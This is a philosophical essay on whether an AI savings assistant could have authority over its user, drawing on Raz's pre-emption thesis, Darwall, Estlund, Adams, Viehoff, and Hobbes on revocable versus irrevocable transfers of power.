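*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) discusses one of Raz's examples. A friend offers Ann a complicated investment, and she has until midnight to accept. She is tired and upset after a long day and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment, whatever that opinion is. Ann doesn't claim that the investment is bad, and her tiredness doesn't make it so.

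On Raz's account, a directive from a genuine authority gives a person a first-order reason to comply and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of her reasons against complying. A pre-emptive reason combines the two. In another of Raz's examples, a commanding officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits that his friend may have a case, but thinks the order means it isn't for him to decide what is best.

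Exclusion has limits. Mara may still think about the excluded reasons, as long as she doesn't act on them. The instruction also replaces only some of her reasons, mainly those it already reflects. If the assistant considered the late fee and her payday before telling her to pay today, weighing them again alongside its instruction would count them twice. Raz wrote that a rule, as a reason for action, "merely relays the force" of the reasons behind it.

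### What second-guessing costs

Raz's main argument for pre-emption compares track records. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than Mara, she might still hope to do best by combining its judgement with her own, for example by treating its reasons as 20% stronger than they seem to her before she decides. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) quotes Raz's reply that she would then make mistakes as often as the authority does when she ends up agreeing with it, and as often as she did before when she still disagrees. She would therefore do better to follow it every time, provided that she has no other information about which of them is right.

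An invented example illustrates how much she could lose. Suppose Mara and the assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether to pay a bill. The assistant is right 90% of the time and Mara 80%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. On average, their answers would come out like this:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
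|---|---|---|
| **Mara right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Mara wrong** | 18 | 2 |

Mara and the assistant disagree on 26 of the 100 questions, and the assistant is right about 18 of these, or 69%. If Mara always follows it, she gets 90 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 85 right on average, from the 72 on which both are right plus half of the 26. The 69% depends on the assumption that their errors are independent, but the 90 and the 85 do not. If both rely on the same misleading bank statement, they will disagree less often, and the assistant will be right in a larger share of their disagreements.

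Suppose that in a tenth of cases Mara has local knowledge, for instance because she was at home when the builder left the fence half finished. In those cases she is right 98% of the time, while the assistant stays at 90%. If she overrules it only in those cases, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.8% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 98%). This is consistent with Raz's argument, which assumes that she has no such information.

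Mara can also feel sure without knowing anything special. She might be certain that her phone bill is wrong because she has forgotten that the price went up in April. Suppose that in another tenth of cases she feels just as sure but is right only 78% of the time. If she overrules the assistant there too, the total falls to 89.6% (0.8 × 90% + 0.1 × 98% + 0.1 × 78%), slightly worse than if she had never overruled it. She doesn't have to be unusually bad at these questions for this to happen, because if she is right 80% of the time overall and 98% of the time in one tenth of cases, she must be right 78% of the time in the rest.

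Mara therefore benefits from overruling the assistant only if she can tell when she has real local knowledge. With these numbers, she needs to have it in more than 60% of the cases in which she overrules the assistant, because she gains eight right answers for every hundred times she does so with local knowledge and loses twelve for every hundred times without it. Her confidence may not be much of a guide, since people in the Wharton experiment stayed confident even when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The totals also count all mistakes equally. If Mara's local knowledge once stopped a £4,000 payment to a dishonest builder, that could make up for a dozen late fees.

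### From action to belief

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her central claim, quoted in McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), is that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces her other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. Zagzebski's test resembles Raz's normal justification condition. A person should treat someone's belief this way if she conscientiously judges that it is more likely to survive her own reflection than a belief she works out for herself. The authority doesn't have to tell her anything. For example, someone who doesn't know where a lecture is can follow a group of people going to it.

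Raz wrote that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

McMyler doubts that pre-emptive reasons for belief make sense. Raz defined exclusionary reasons as reasons for not acting on other reasons, so they help answer questions about what to do. To work out whether her account will be empty by the 28th, Mara needs evidence about the account. Whether she should base her belief on a particular piece of evidence is a different question, and McMyler doesn't see how answering it could count for or against the claim that the account will be empty. He allows that Zagzebski may mean something slightly different by pre-emption.

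He also objects that pre-emption is too common to explain what is special about authority. Zagzebski applies her account of belief to thermometers and satellite navigation. McMyler agrees that a driver may be justified in letting the device determine which exit to take, but he denies that the driver is obeying it. Like Owens, he suggests that real authority, over beliefs as well as actions, involves a shift of responsibility, which only an agent can take on. If he is right, Mara can let the assistant's forecast replace her own, as she lets a thermometer replace her guess about the temperature, without coming under its authority in this stronger sense.

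The invented figures suggest another problem with pre-emptive belief. When Mara and the assistant agree, they are right 72 times out of 74 (97%), but when they disagree, the assistant is right only 69% of the time. If she ignored her own view, she would be 90% confident in the assistant's answer in both cases. So even when she should act on that answer, her own helps her judge how much to trust it. Suppose the assistant thinks a request for £900 is really from her builder and Mara thinks it isn't. With only a 69% chance that the assistant is right, it is worth phoning the builder before she pays.

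### Deferring unless something goes wrong

Lange considers a version of Zagzebski's view that he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, when a user recognises an AI system as an epistemic authority in some domain, its output should replace her own reasons for or against a belief. Balancing its output against her own evidence, or any other "half-measure", risks making her less accurate. Lange sees the appeal of this view because some systems in narrow domains don't get tired and are more consistent than human experts. But he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to pre-emption more serious.

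The first objection is that authorities can overlook things that a non-expert knows. Users may assume that an AI system has already allowed for what they know, because its record may be excellent and its reasoning hard to inspect. Mara might pay the builder because she assumes the assistant knows about the fence.

People can also get stuck with a bad authority, especially in a community that has taught them to trust it. Lange worries that AI systems can have this effect less visibly, by shaping what their users see and believe. He adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might make someone question a human expert. This last claim seems too strong for chatbots, since Mara could ask hers the same question in different words and see whether the answers match.

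Finally, pre-emption can cut people off from the grounds for their own beliefs. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI system's unexplained diagnosis is left without reasons for that diagnosis. This objection applies more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which can give reasons for its answers, though those reasons may be bad. The Wharton chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people who consulted it usually accepted those answers.

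Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, which treats the system's output as a contributory reason, one that a user combines with her own reasons. In practice, he thinks she should defer unless one of four triggers occurs:

| Trigger | When it occurs | How it might arise for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The question lies outside the system's validated domain | She asks a budgeting assistant about inheritance tax |
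| Reliability undermining | There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | It has twice forgotten her annual insurance payment |
| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | Her accountant gives her different advice |
| Novel evidence | The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | She knows that the fence is unfinished |

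When a trigger occurs, the user should withhold or reconsider her deference. She might give the system the missing information and ask again, or weigh her own reasons against its answer. Lange admits that few current systems are likely to qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice the triggers. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close.

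This procedure is closer to pre-emption than it first appears. Under Lange's definition, Mara should combine the assistant's output with her own reasons, but if there is no trigger, she defers, as a pre-emptionist would. The triggers also mostly fit Raz's theory. Raz limited authority to matters on which the subject does better by following it. This condition covers domain mismatch and recurring errors, and a conflicting expert gives Mara reason to doubt that it holds. Novel evidence is harder to fit because it comes up case by case, but Raz could allow for it too if an instruction replaces only the reasons it reflects.

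The clearest remaining difference is about confidence. On a total evidence view, Mara should be less sure of the assistant's answer whenever she would have answered differently, even without a trigger. Lange's procedure doesn't include this adjustment because it covers only whether to believe a claim or its opposite.

Raz never replied to Lange because he died in May 2022 (Finnis, *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy), before Lange, Quigley and Himma published their papers. Judging from his earlier work, he would probably have accepted the first two triggers but worried about the fourth. A user who looks for overlooked evidence every time she dislikes an answer is second-guessing the authority again. With the invented figures, the fourth trigger would help Mara only if she were right more than 60% of the time when she thought she had local knowledge.

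### Obeying out of habit

Quigley agrees with Raz that authority varies from person to person and that following it should help people act on their own reasons, but he rejects exclusion. He writes about the law, which has to be simple enough for everyone to follow and so is wrong in some cases. Raz allowed experts to decide for themselves in their own fields, so a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe. But Quigley points out that someone with no expertise may happen to know something important about one case, which he calls accidental expertise.

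Suppose that during a pandemic the government reasonably bans travel between districts. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away in another district and can't get proper care. She knows less about pandemics than the government does, but it still seems clear that she should go and help. Quigley also discusses the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which said in early 2020 that masks were useful only for medical staff and people who knew or strongly suspected they were infected. Even a non-expert could see that this was inconsistent, because medical staff would wear masks whether or not they were infected. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic without medical credentials, criticised the policy in March, and the CDC changed it in April.

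Cases like these could come up almost anywhere, so people can't list in advance the matters on which an authority binds them. To find out whether an instruction binds her, a person would have to think about whether to follow it in this case. But under exclusion, she may not act on the reasons she would have to consider.

Quigley proposes a habit of obedience instead. A habit in his sense is automatic, but people can train it and unusual circumstances can interrupt it. A commuter takes her usual route without thinking until she sees roadworks, and then she considers every relevant reason. She may still defer if she realizes she doesn't know enough to decide. She also has some reason to stick to a good habit in doubtful cases, because breaking the habit weakens it.

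In another of Quigley's examples, an employee normally doesn't consider leaving work early, because it isn't worth thinking about every day. While chatting about this policy over lunch, he realises that today would be an ideal day to leave, since he has nothing useful to do and hasn't left early for months. If the policy were exclusionary, he would have to ignore this conclusion, which Quigley reasonably finds bizarre, whereas a habit would let him act on it and go home.

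Raz had considered similar objections in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he distinguished clear mistakes from significant ones. It may take expertise to tell that a directive is badly wrong, but some mistakes are so clear that people can spot them without going through the underlying reasoning. He allowed that clear mistakes could limit an authority's power. Quigley replies that many mistakes are suspicious without being obvious. A bomber pilot late in the Second World War might have heard that destroying a city would end the war sooner and save lives. He couldn't have dismissed this at once, but he should have thought about it before taking part.

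Raz later says that important matters call for more inquiry, which might let Mara investigate a doubtful instruction about her pension. But Quigley argues that if she may consider everything about that instruction, exclusion applies only to unimportant cases and those she never thinks to question.

Raz would probably reply that the habit proposal only postpones the problem. Once something interrupts Mara's habit, she must again decide whether to trust herself over a better judge, and her track record is no better than before. Quigley answers that she can require more confidence before disobeying, say 75% instead of 51%. That would help if she were usually right when she felt 75% sure, but not if her confidence were unreliable.

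The law can't be rewritten for one woman's sick relative, but Mara can tell the savings assistant about the fence and ask again. If it uses the information properly, she may have no need to overrule it. But her habit is safe only if something interrupts it when it should. Roadworks are easy to see, but a mistaken payment may look like any other. A provider could have the assistant flag unusual payments for her to check.

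### Does exclusion do any work?

Himma accepts that exclusionary reasons are a coherent idea but argues that people never need them. Considering an offer is itself an act, and Ann has ordinary first-order reasons not to do it when she is tired. Jeremy can treat his order as a very weighty reason that only something like gross injustice outweighs. Even if someone offered Mara a trillion dollars to torture a person for ten seconds, she wouldn't need to exclude the money from consideration, because the moral reasons against torture would outweigh it.

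Himma adds that Raz's examples show only that people can reason with exclusionary reasons without being irrational, not that anyone has to. Raz introduced his account of rules as a "proposal". Himma thinks that if first-order reasons can do everything exclusionary reasons do, this suggests that exclusionary reasons don't exist.

Raz said that Ann's fatigue "does not affect the balance of reasons" about the investment. Given this and his remark about relaying force, he would probably have replied that Himma gives directives too much weight. If the instruction to pay today only relays the reason provided by a £15 late fee, it can't add much weight of its own, so its weight doesn't explain why it should settle the matter. Himma could answer that the instruction is also evidence of what Mara's reasons favour, and that evidence from a better judge can be strong. This would explain, without exclusion,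 why she should usually follow the instruction.

Ann's case is a harder test if she thinks about the offer anyway and decides at eleven o'clock that it is excellent, because her reasons not to consider it no longer help. Raz can say that she still shouldn't act on her conclusion, because she is tired. Himma can say that a tired person's conclusion is weak evidence that the investment is good. Both answers seem adequate, so Himma is probably right that people could in principle manage without exclusionary reasons. In practice, though, a tired person can follow "don't act on what you think tonight" much more easily than an instruction to work out how far to discount her own opinion.

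## Does better judgement give a right to control?

Mara may do best to let the assistant's judgement about her bills replace her own, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to order her to pay them. People often have good reason to follow someone who has no right to give them orders. The philosophers David Estlund, Stephen Darwall and Kenneth Einar Himma have all used this point to argue against the idea that benefit creates authority, though they disagree about what else authority requires.

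### Correct, but not the boss

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) is partly a reply to people who think the wise should rule. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he objects that a person can be correct without being anyone's boss. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Raz could say that he never makes this inference. The accountant on the train would have authority over Mara only if he passed Raz's tests as well as knowing more than she does, and only if she could find out that he passed them. She can't check a stranger's record, so he has no authority over her.

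But suppose they take the same train every Tuesday for a year. She compares his suggestions with her bank statements and finds that he is right nearly every time. He now seems to pass. Yet if he tells her to pay off the credit card first and she doesn't, she has been unwise at most, and she doesn't seem to have broken any duty.

### Darwall's savings expert

Darwall published a similar case in 2010, which McBride (2011) discusses in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. In it, Darwall has reasons to save for his retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others. He would act on those reasons better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and he has no sufficient reason not to. He also stipulates that he would do best if he treated her as someone who can tell him to do things, not just advise him. Raz's test then seems to give her authority over him, but Darwall thinks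 she clearly has none.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that benefit is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that one person has authority over another. Suppose someone offers Mara £1,000 to believe that it is raining. The money gives her a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence of rain. Similarly, a bigger pension gives Darwall a reason to act as if the expert had a right to command him, but it doesn't show that she has that right.

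Darwall thinks authority requires accountability. If the expert had authority over him, he would have to answer to her for ignoring her directives, and she would have grounds for complaint. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain this with his example of someone standing on your foot. You can demand that he move because you have a right that he not stand there, not because his moving would have good results or because you know more than he does. In Darwall's view, benefit seems to create authority only where people are already accountable to one another. Mara's landlord has grounds for complaint if she doesn't pay the rent, but nobody does if she saves too little for herself.

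Raz replied the same year. He agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that she passes his test. She has epistemic authority, so Darwall should take her word that a particular pension fund is right for him. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do. He therefore gains nothing more by treating her opinion as an order.

McBride works out what this reply assumes. An authority must know more than the person it directs. If the expert's instruction tells him what she knows, she no longer knows more than he does about that question, and the instruction fails Raz's test. The instruction can inform him in this way only if he is able to know that she knows better, since otherwise he would have no grounds for believing her. The same thing happens with each new question, so the expert never acquires authority over his savings.

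The reply answers the counterexample, but it also leaves Mara's assistant with much less authority than it seemed to have. When the assistant says "Pay the electricity bill today", it is telling her that today is the best day to pay. Once she believes this, she has little further reason to treat the instruction as binding.

Raz thought instructions do more than inform when they coordinate people or set an exact boundary where none exists. For example, if the system that schedules car charging on Mara's street gives her 3 a.m., she couldn't have worked that out earlier, because there was no right time until the system assigned one. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a careful person with her income saves £90 a week or £95. Someone has to choose a figure, but Mara can do that herself.

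The £200 limit is a harder case, because it helps Mara without giving her any new information. If authority requires superior knowledge, the limit involves no authority. This is plausible, because the limit works by blocking the payment and doesn't need to give her a duty not to make it.

This reply doesn't address another of Darwall's complaints. Raz himself says that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey, but his test is only about how well people act on their reasons. Raz allowed that his account might leave something out, but doubted that Darwall's additions would improve it. Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism. Still, Darwall seems right about cases like his own examples, in which a person who ignores good advice hurts only himself.

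### Authorities everywhere

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), Himma considers two things that Raz's test might establish. It might justify a person in letting someone's directives replace her own judgement, or it might show when a state is morally legitimate. Himma argues that it does neither. So he would deny even that Mara's better record with the assistant justifies her in letting its word replace her own judgement, though she could still give it a great deal of weight.

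One worry behind such objections is that we have reasons bearing on almost everything we do, so if benefit is enough to give someone authority over us, we will be under authorities everywhere. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams mentions as possible authorities reliable computers, personal trainers, cooking instructors, financial advisers and perhaps anyone slightly wiser than we are.

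Raz can exclude some of these with his independence condition, since people should decide many matters for themselves even if they decide badly. Adams replies that this condition concerns when it is desirable for people to decide, whereas authority depends on when they have a right to. For example, an interior designer might greatly improve Mara's flat, but he still needs her permission to enter.

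A defender of Raz could also give up the word "right". In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens notes that someone might have the power to issue binding commands without a right to be obeyed. Adams agrees that people need not owe their obedience to the person in command. Perhaps Mara has a duty to follow the assistant's payment schedule but owes it to her landlord. This would meet the objection that a better judge has no right to her obedience, but it wouldn't explain why this assistant's instructions bind her when her neighbour's identical assistant could produce the same ones.

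### What a commander has to justify

Adams starts with one person giving another an order. If a stranger in the street tells a smoker to stop smoking, she may well ask who he thinks he is. He is probably right about cigarettes, but he offends her by setting himself above her on a question about her own life.

People who give commands also ask others to make themselves vulnerable. Adams gives the example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours may have planned their days around his regular walk. If he stayed home one day without knowing they relied on him, they could hardly feel betrayed, but they could if he had demanded that they rely on him. Someone who gives orders makes this kind of demand, so Adams thinks the commander's position needs justification as much as the subject's deference does.

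Adams sets four conditions for authority, all of which must hold:

| Condition | What it requires | How Mara's assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The subject already has a duty important enough to override her right to decide for herself | She owes rent, but has no duty to others to build up savings |
| Precedence | She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following her own judgement | Probably met for routine bills |
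| Acceptance | The commander understands that it has authority and accepts responsibility for using it | Doubtful for software, though a provider could meet it |
| Trustworthiness | The commander is competent, and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that suits what is at stake | Depends on the provider's incentives as well as the assistant's accuracy |

The precedence condition is essentially Raz's test, limited to duties. In Adams's main example, you are hiking with a doctor friend and find several badly injured people far from help. You have a duty to help them, and she knows how. If she also accepts responsibility for directing you and means well, you must do what she says. But if she mainly wants to study hiking injuries, she has no authority over you, although you might still learn from listening to her.

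On this account, the savings expert has no authority because Darwall has no duty to save, so Raz's argument about knowledge isn't needed. Adams also gives consent more importance than Raz did. An employee who agrees to a contract creates the duty that the first condition requires, even if she had no such duty before. Her employer must still accept responsibility and be trustworthy, and her agreement can't make an unfit employer fit to command. Adams therefore combines the two families of accounts.

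### Authority as a way to control what people do

Viehoff (2025) demands much less in *Authority and Control*, a draft written for a colloquium in Heidelberg. Viehoff describes authority as a tool for controlling another person's actions just by telling her what to do. For example, a head chef can change the fish from fried to poached with one sentence and adjust the other dishes to match. She could also control her cooks with threats or bribes, but then she would have to check their work and punish or pay them.

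Viehoff's justification follows from this description. Normally, one person has authority over another when it is valuable for the first to control what the second does, and the second has an undefeated reason to help bring about that value. The benefit can go to either of them or to others, such as the pedestrians a speed limit protects.

It matters that the control itself has value, not just the action. If the fish cook decides by himself to poach the fish, tonight's dinner may be fine, but the head chef couldn't have planned the menu around it. This distinction gives a better answer to Darwall than Raz's own. Darwall's retirement depends on his buying the right fund, and the expert's control over whether he buys it adds nothing. Mara's bills are similar. Control adds something when a system schedules car charging for a whole street. It might also help if Mara and her husband want a neutral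 party to settle who should pay for the fence. Viehoff makes this point about two friends who find treasure and can't agree how to share it.

However, Viehoff reaches this result partly by setting a weaker standard for what counts as authority. On his view, directives need not create moral duties, and people need not act because of a directive as long as they reliably do what it requires. He also holds that authority can be objectionable, since one person's word might settle what another ought to do even though it is wrong for him to have that much control over her. If an AI system had authority in this sense, its users would still need to ask whether it should have that authority.

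### Refusals that don't count

Estlund thinks being right isn't enough to give someone authority, but he doesn't think authority requires actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to follow her instructions so they can help the injured. The passenger refuses. On an ordinary consent account, she has no authority over him. Estlund replies that the passenger was wrong to refuse, so the refusal is void, and the flight attendant has the authority she would have had if the passenger had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

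Estlund supports this by comparing refusal with consent. If someone agrees at gunpoint, her consent has no effect because of how the gunman got it. Estlund argues that if consent can be void, refusal can be too.

But wrongful refusals often do count. Suppose Mara's neighbour badly needs a ladder and she refuses, out of spite, to lend him hers. She acts wrongly, but he still isn't allowed to take it. Estlund therefore needs to explain why refusing to come under someone's authority is different from refusing to lend a ladder, and wrongness doesn't explain the difference because both refusals are wrong.

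Normative consent cannot justify a savings assistant's control, because Mara wrongs nobody by refusing it. It would be more relevant to a system that directs passengers out of a burning tunnel, where one person's refusal to cooperate could endanger the rest.

### Could an AI system have the required standing?

Earp and colleagues write that when a hierarchy works well, people in superior roles have a stake in the outcome, suit the role, and earn trust, partly by taking responsibility for difficult decisions. An AI supervisor could have the goal of keeping staff productive and satisfied, but Earp and colleagues say this goal would reflect the employer's stake in the business.

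Earp and colleagues also imagine an AI teacher that explains things well, notices when pupils are confused and sets good assignments. Pupils, parents and school administrators might come to feel that the class ought to hand in its homework because the AI teacher said so. They call this informal authority, and leave open whether it could be more than that. Anyone who inferred a duty to obey from the AI teacher's skill alone would commit Estlund's fallacy.

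*Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (Miller, 2025) argues that existing robots cannot hold institutional roles in the full sense. A police officer's right to arrest people comes partly from the good of public safety, and moral principles such as not killing the innocent limit what she may do. To hold her role, she must be able to judge whether an end justifies the means, which Miller thinks robots can't do because they aren't moral agents. They can do tasks in a police station, but they can't have an officer's rights and duties. Miller is mainly interested in robots working alongside or under people, but the argument also applies to robots in charge, because a machine that can't hold an office can't have the power of command that belongs to that office.

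Miller argues in part that robots can't recognise moral properties. This is less obvious for language models. Earp and colleagues note that these models often give moral judgements and reasons much like people's. Sceptics answer that the models don't understand or endorse what they produce. Even if the sceptics are wrong, a system that judges well might be unable to take responsibility for its orders, so Miller's case doesn't depend entirely on how well the system judges.

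In *The Death of the Legal Author*, the legal theorists Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT can produce legal texts without any intention of its own, which they take to support the view that law can exist without an intention behind its creation. They describe a law that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, had already adopted when a councillor revealed in November 2023 that ChatGPT had written it from his 49-word prompt.

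That law shows the difference between writing a directive and having the standing to issue it. ChatGPT wrote the text, but it became law because the council adopted it. If the councillor had posted the same text to every household without a vote, nobody would have had to obey it. Raz's practical requirements are that directives reach people and that people can identify them. A leaflet could meet both, so these requirements don't capture the difference.

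Viehoff gives an example more favourable to machine authority. An infant princess tells an elderly servant what to do, and expects him to do it, but she is too young to understand what a duty is. Viehoff thinks she has authority over him anyway. If he is right, an AI system wouldn't need to understand or intend the duties that its instructions create. But the princess has her position because other people maintain a monarchy and have given her a place in it. An AI system could perhaps have authority in the same way, through a government or company that backs its instructions.

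Adams's treatment of institutions supports this possibility. A clerk need not be personally trustworthy to exercise the authority of her office, because that authority comes from the institution. The institution as a whole has to be trustworthy and accept responsibility. Miller could agree that an institution may issue instructions through a machine without giving the machine an office. So the most plausible kind of "AI authority" belongs to an accountable body that uses an AI system, and people would have to judge that body's standing as well as the system's accuracy.

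### Who answers for the machine's orders?

Owens says that a binding command shifts responsibility from the person who obeys to the commander, rather than leaving them to share it. A soldier ordered to confiscate a car can refer the car's owner to his officer. By contrast, if Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, and James leaves his family for the day, the family might blame them both. James still has to answer for going, even if loyalty obliged him to go.

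Responsibility doesn't shift in this way when there is no order. If the soldier mishandles explosives on his own initiative, and the army should have issued rules but didn't, he and the army share the responsibility.

If the assistant can't take responsibility, Mara isn't bound by its instruction to pay her credit card before her rent, and she has to answer to her landlord herself. The assistant's provider could take responsibility by telling customers that they act on the provider's authority when they follow the assistant. If the provider only failed to prevent a bad instruction, it would be more like the army that neglected its rules, and would share the blame without relieving Mara of hers.

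Legislators have faced the same problem. A Massachusetts senator used ChatGPT to help draft a bill in 2023, and *The Death of the Legal Author* quotes a clause from it that attributes any errors to the human authors, not the language model. This rule is sensible for a legislature, whose members can read a bill before they vote, but it would be less fair to a worker who must follow an AI scheduler she can't inspect. Earp and colleagues warn that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly admit, while the people who operate the systems take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures.

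Owens understands liberty as being answerable for what one does, and thinks commands threaten it by taking that responsibility away. An assistant that can't take responsibility for Mara's choices can't deprive her of liberty in this sense, even if it can still block her card.

### Should machines have to meet a lower standard?

Someone could object that philosophers designed these requirements for human rulers, and that they have less force when applied to algorithms. We don't expect a thermostat, for example, to accept responsibility for the temperature. The stranger's order to the smoker is insulting partly because one person is setting himself above another. An assistant gains no status by telling Mara to pay a bill, and it has no relatives to favour or pride to protect. If a commander has to appreciate the seriousness of giving orders mainly because people with power are often careless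 or cruel, perhaps testing and outside audits could protect Mara just as well.

This argument is most convincing when applied to insult. People probably do mind less when software corrects them than when a neighbour does, and they may be right to. But if a bad instruction costs Mara £480, she loses the same amount whether or not anyone looked down on her. The company behind the assistant can also have motives the software lacks, such as wanting to sell her its own savings account.

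The thermostat example also supports the other side. We don't expect a thermostat to accept responsibility, because we don't think it has authority over anyone. Good testing could make an AI system safe to rely on, which may be a good reason to hold it to different standards from a human adviser. But being safe to rely on wouldn't explain how the system could impose a duty on someone.

### Is it enough that deferring is wise?

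Raz himself came to say that the expert in cases like Darwall's has only epistemic authority. Most of what a savings assistant tells its user is of this kind. The benefit account can show that Mara would be wise to follow the assistant's payment schedule, and even that she should usually do so without rechecking the reasons. If she ignores the schedule and pays a £15 late fee, she has made a mistake, but she hasn't wronged the assistant or its provider.

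That is nearly all Mara needs. She can follow good advice because it is good, permit the assistant to move her money, and set a spending limit that she can lift, all without owing anyone obedience. Many disputes about an AI system's authority over its user may therefore matter less to her than whether the system is reliable and whose interests it serves.

Other people may need more than optional advice. If each household on Mara's street can ignore the charging schedule, it may fail for everyone, so they have some reason to want it to be binding. An employer who wants staff to take orders from an AI scheduler has to show why they must comply and who will answer for the results. It isn't enough to show that the scheduler usually plans their shifts better than they would.

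Better judgement alone also doesn't give a system the right to stop its user against her will. If the provider refuses to lift the £200 limit in June, it may be correct that Mara will regret buying the coat, but its better judgement doesn't entitle it to keep the limit in place.

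## Is deference a one-time transfer or a revocable relation?

In January Mara wanted a £200 limit on her purchases, and in June she wants it removed. Whether the provider has to lift it depends partly on how long her January decision lasts, which is a separate question from where authority comes from. A person can consent once and for all, as when she sells a bicycle, or she may have to keep consenting, as when she lets a friend sleep in her spare room. Benefit varies in the same way. Most services must remain useful, but a few are useful only because the user can't get out of them.

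| | One decision settles it | It can end later |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Hobbes: subjects authorise a sovereign and cannot take the power back | Locke: the people may remove rulers who betray their trust. Agency: a principal may dismiss her agent |
| **Benefit** | Precommitment: a person does better because she cannot change her mind | Raz: authority lasts only while she does better by following it |

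Authority is revoked when the user decides to end it, and it lapses when a condition of its justification no longer holds. Mara revokes the assistant's authority by cancelling the service. If that authority depends on the assistant handling her bills better than she would, it lapses once the assistant no longer does so, whatever she decides. The table slightly simplifies Hobbes and Locke. Hobbes rules out revocation but allows for lapse, and Locke lets the people take their power back only for a good reason.

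### What the Romans gave their emperor

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that whatever the emperor decides has the force of law, because the Roman people conferred all their power on him through the *lex regia*, or royal law. In *Marsilius of Padua*, Koçak-Şimşek (2020) describes how medieval lawyers argued about this passage after the law school at Bologna revived the study of Roman law. The argument had political consequences because German emperors claimed northern Italy, its cities had begun to govern themselves, and the popes wanted influence there too.

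These lawyers, known as Glossators because they wrote glosses (notes) on the old texts, agreed that the power to make laws had originally belonged to the people, but disagreed about whether the people could take it back. Most seem to have favoured a *translatio*, an irrevocable transfer. Lothair, among them, held that the people had handed over all their rights and so could no longer make laws. Azo of Bologna, who wrote in the decades around 1200, thought the people had made only a *concessio*, or grant, which gave the emperor an office and the use of the power but left the power itself with them. He wrote that they were "nevertheless able to revoke that transfer at a later stage".

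The two views differ much as selling a flat differs from letting it. A buyer and a tenant can both live there and keep strangers out, but only the buyer owns it. Azo's view also fits his wider theory of jurisdiction, the authority to declare what the law is. He thought many people held this authority in different degrees, including emperors, kings, city magistrates and even fathers. So giving an emperor a great deal of it needn't leave everyone else with none.

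Both sides were interpreting the same text, whose wording didn't settle the matter. "All their power" sounds like a complete transfer, but a landlord can let all of her flat and still own it. Mara's instruction to "manage my savings" is just as unclear. In her case a grant is the much more natural reading, because she wanted someone to do a job and the provider can do it without permanently owning the right. A company that claims a complete transfer should have to show that she intended one.

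Marsilius of Padua reframed the dispute in *The Defender of the Peace* (1324). As Koçak-Şimşek reads him, the people make a contract with one another, not with a ruler, to create a legislative body that acts in their name. This body has irrevocable authority and decides what other institutions there will be. On this view, a political order can have a permanent authority without giving any ruler a permanent claim to his post.

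### Hobbes's case against taking it back

Hobbes argues in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (reprinted by Standard Ebooks as *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*) that the transfer is irrevocable. Subjects covenant with one another, so if all but one man deposed the sovereign, they would break their covenant with that man. They would also be taking what now belongs to the sovereign, so they need his permission too. And since each subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does, a rebel he punishes is the author of his own punishment.

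Hobbes also considers a sovereign who accepts power on conditions. If some subjects say he has broken those conditions and others disagree, there is "no judge to decide the controversy". The subjects then have to fight about it, which is what they set up a sovereign to avoid.

At the end of the chapter, Hobbes replies to the complaint that life under such a ruler would be miserable. He says people's passions and self-love act as magnifying glasses that make every small payment look like a great grievance, and that people lack the telescopes (moral and civil science) to see the distant disasters these payments prevent. This is an argument about benefit within a theory of consent. Hobbes thinks subjects should be unable to leave partly because they are bad at judging when leaving would make them better off.

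Hobbes's arguments about promises to fellow subjects and the missing judge hardly apply to Mara. She promised the provider's other customers nothing, so cancelling breaks no promise to them, and a court can decide whether the provider kept to its terms. His point about magnifying glasses is more troubling, because in June a coat she can't have may well seem more important than a bill due in December. But his argument depends on the alternative being catastrophic. He thought the worst government was scarcely noticeable beside the horrors of civil war, and an overdraft isn't comparable.

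### When protection stops

Even Hobbes doesn't bind subjects to their sovereign forever. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that their obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. If an invader destroys the king's army, the king's subjects are free because their obligation has lapsed, even though none of them has revoked it.

Hobbes also limits submission while the sovereign still rules. A subject may disobey an order to go without food, air, medicine or anything else he needs to live. Rebels who expect to be executed may defend one another, even though their rebellion was unjust.

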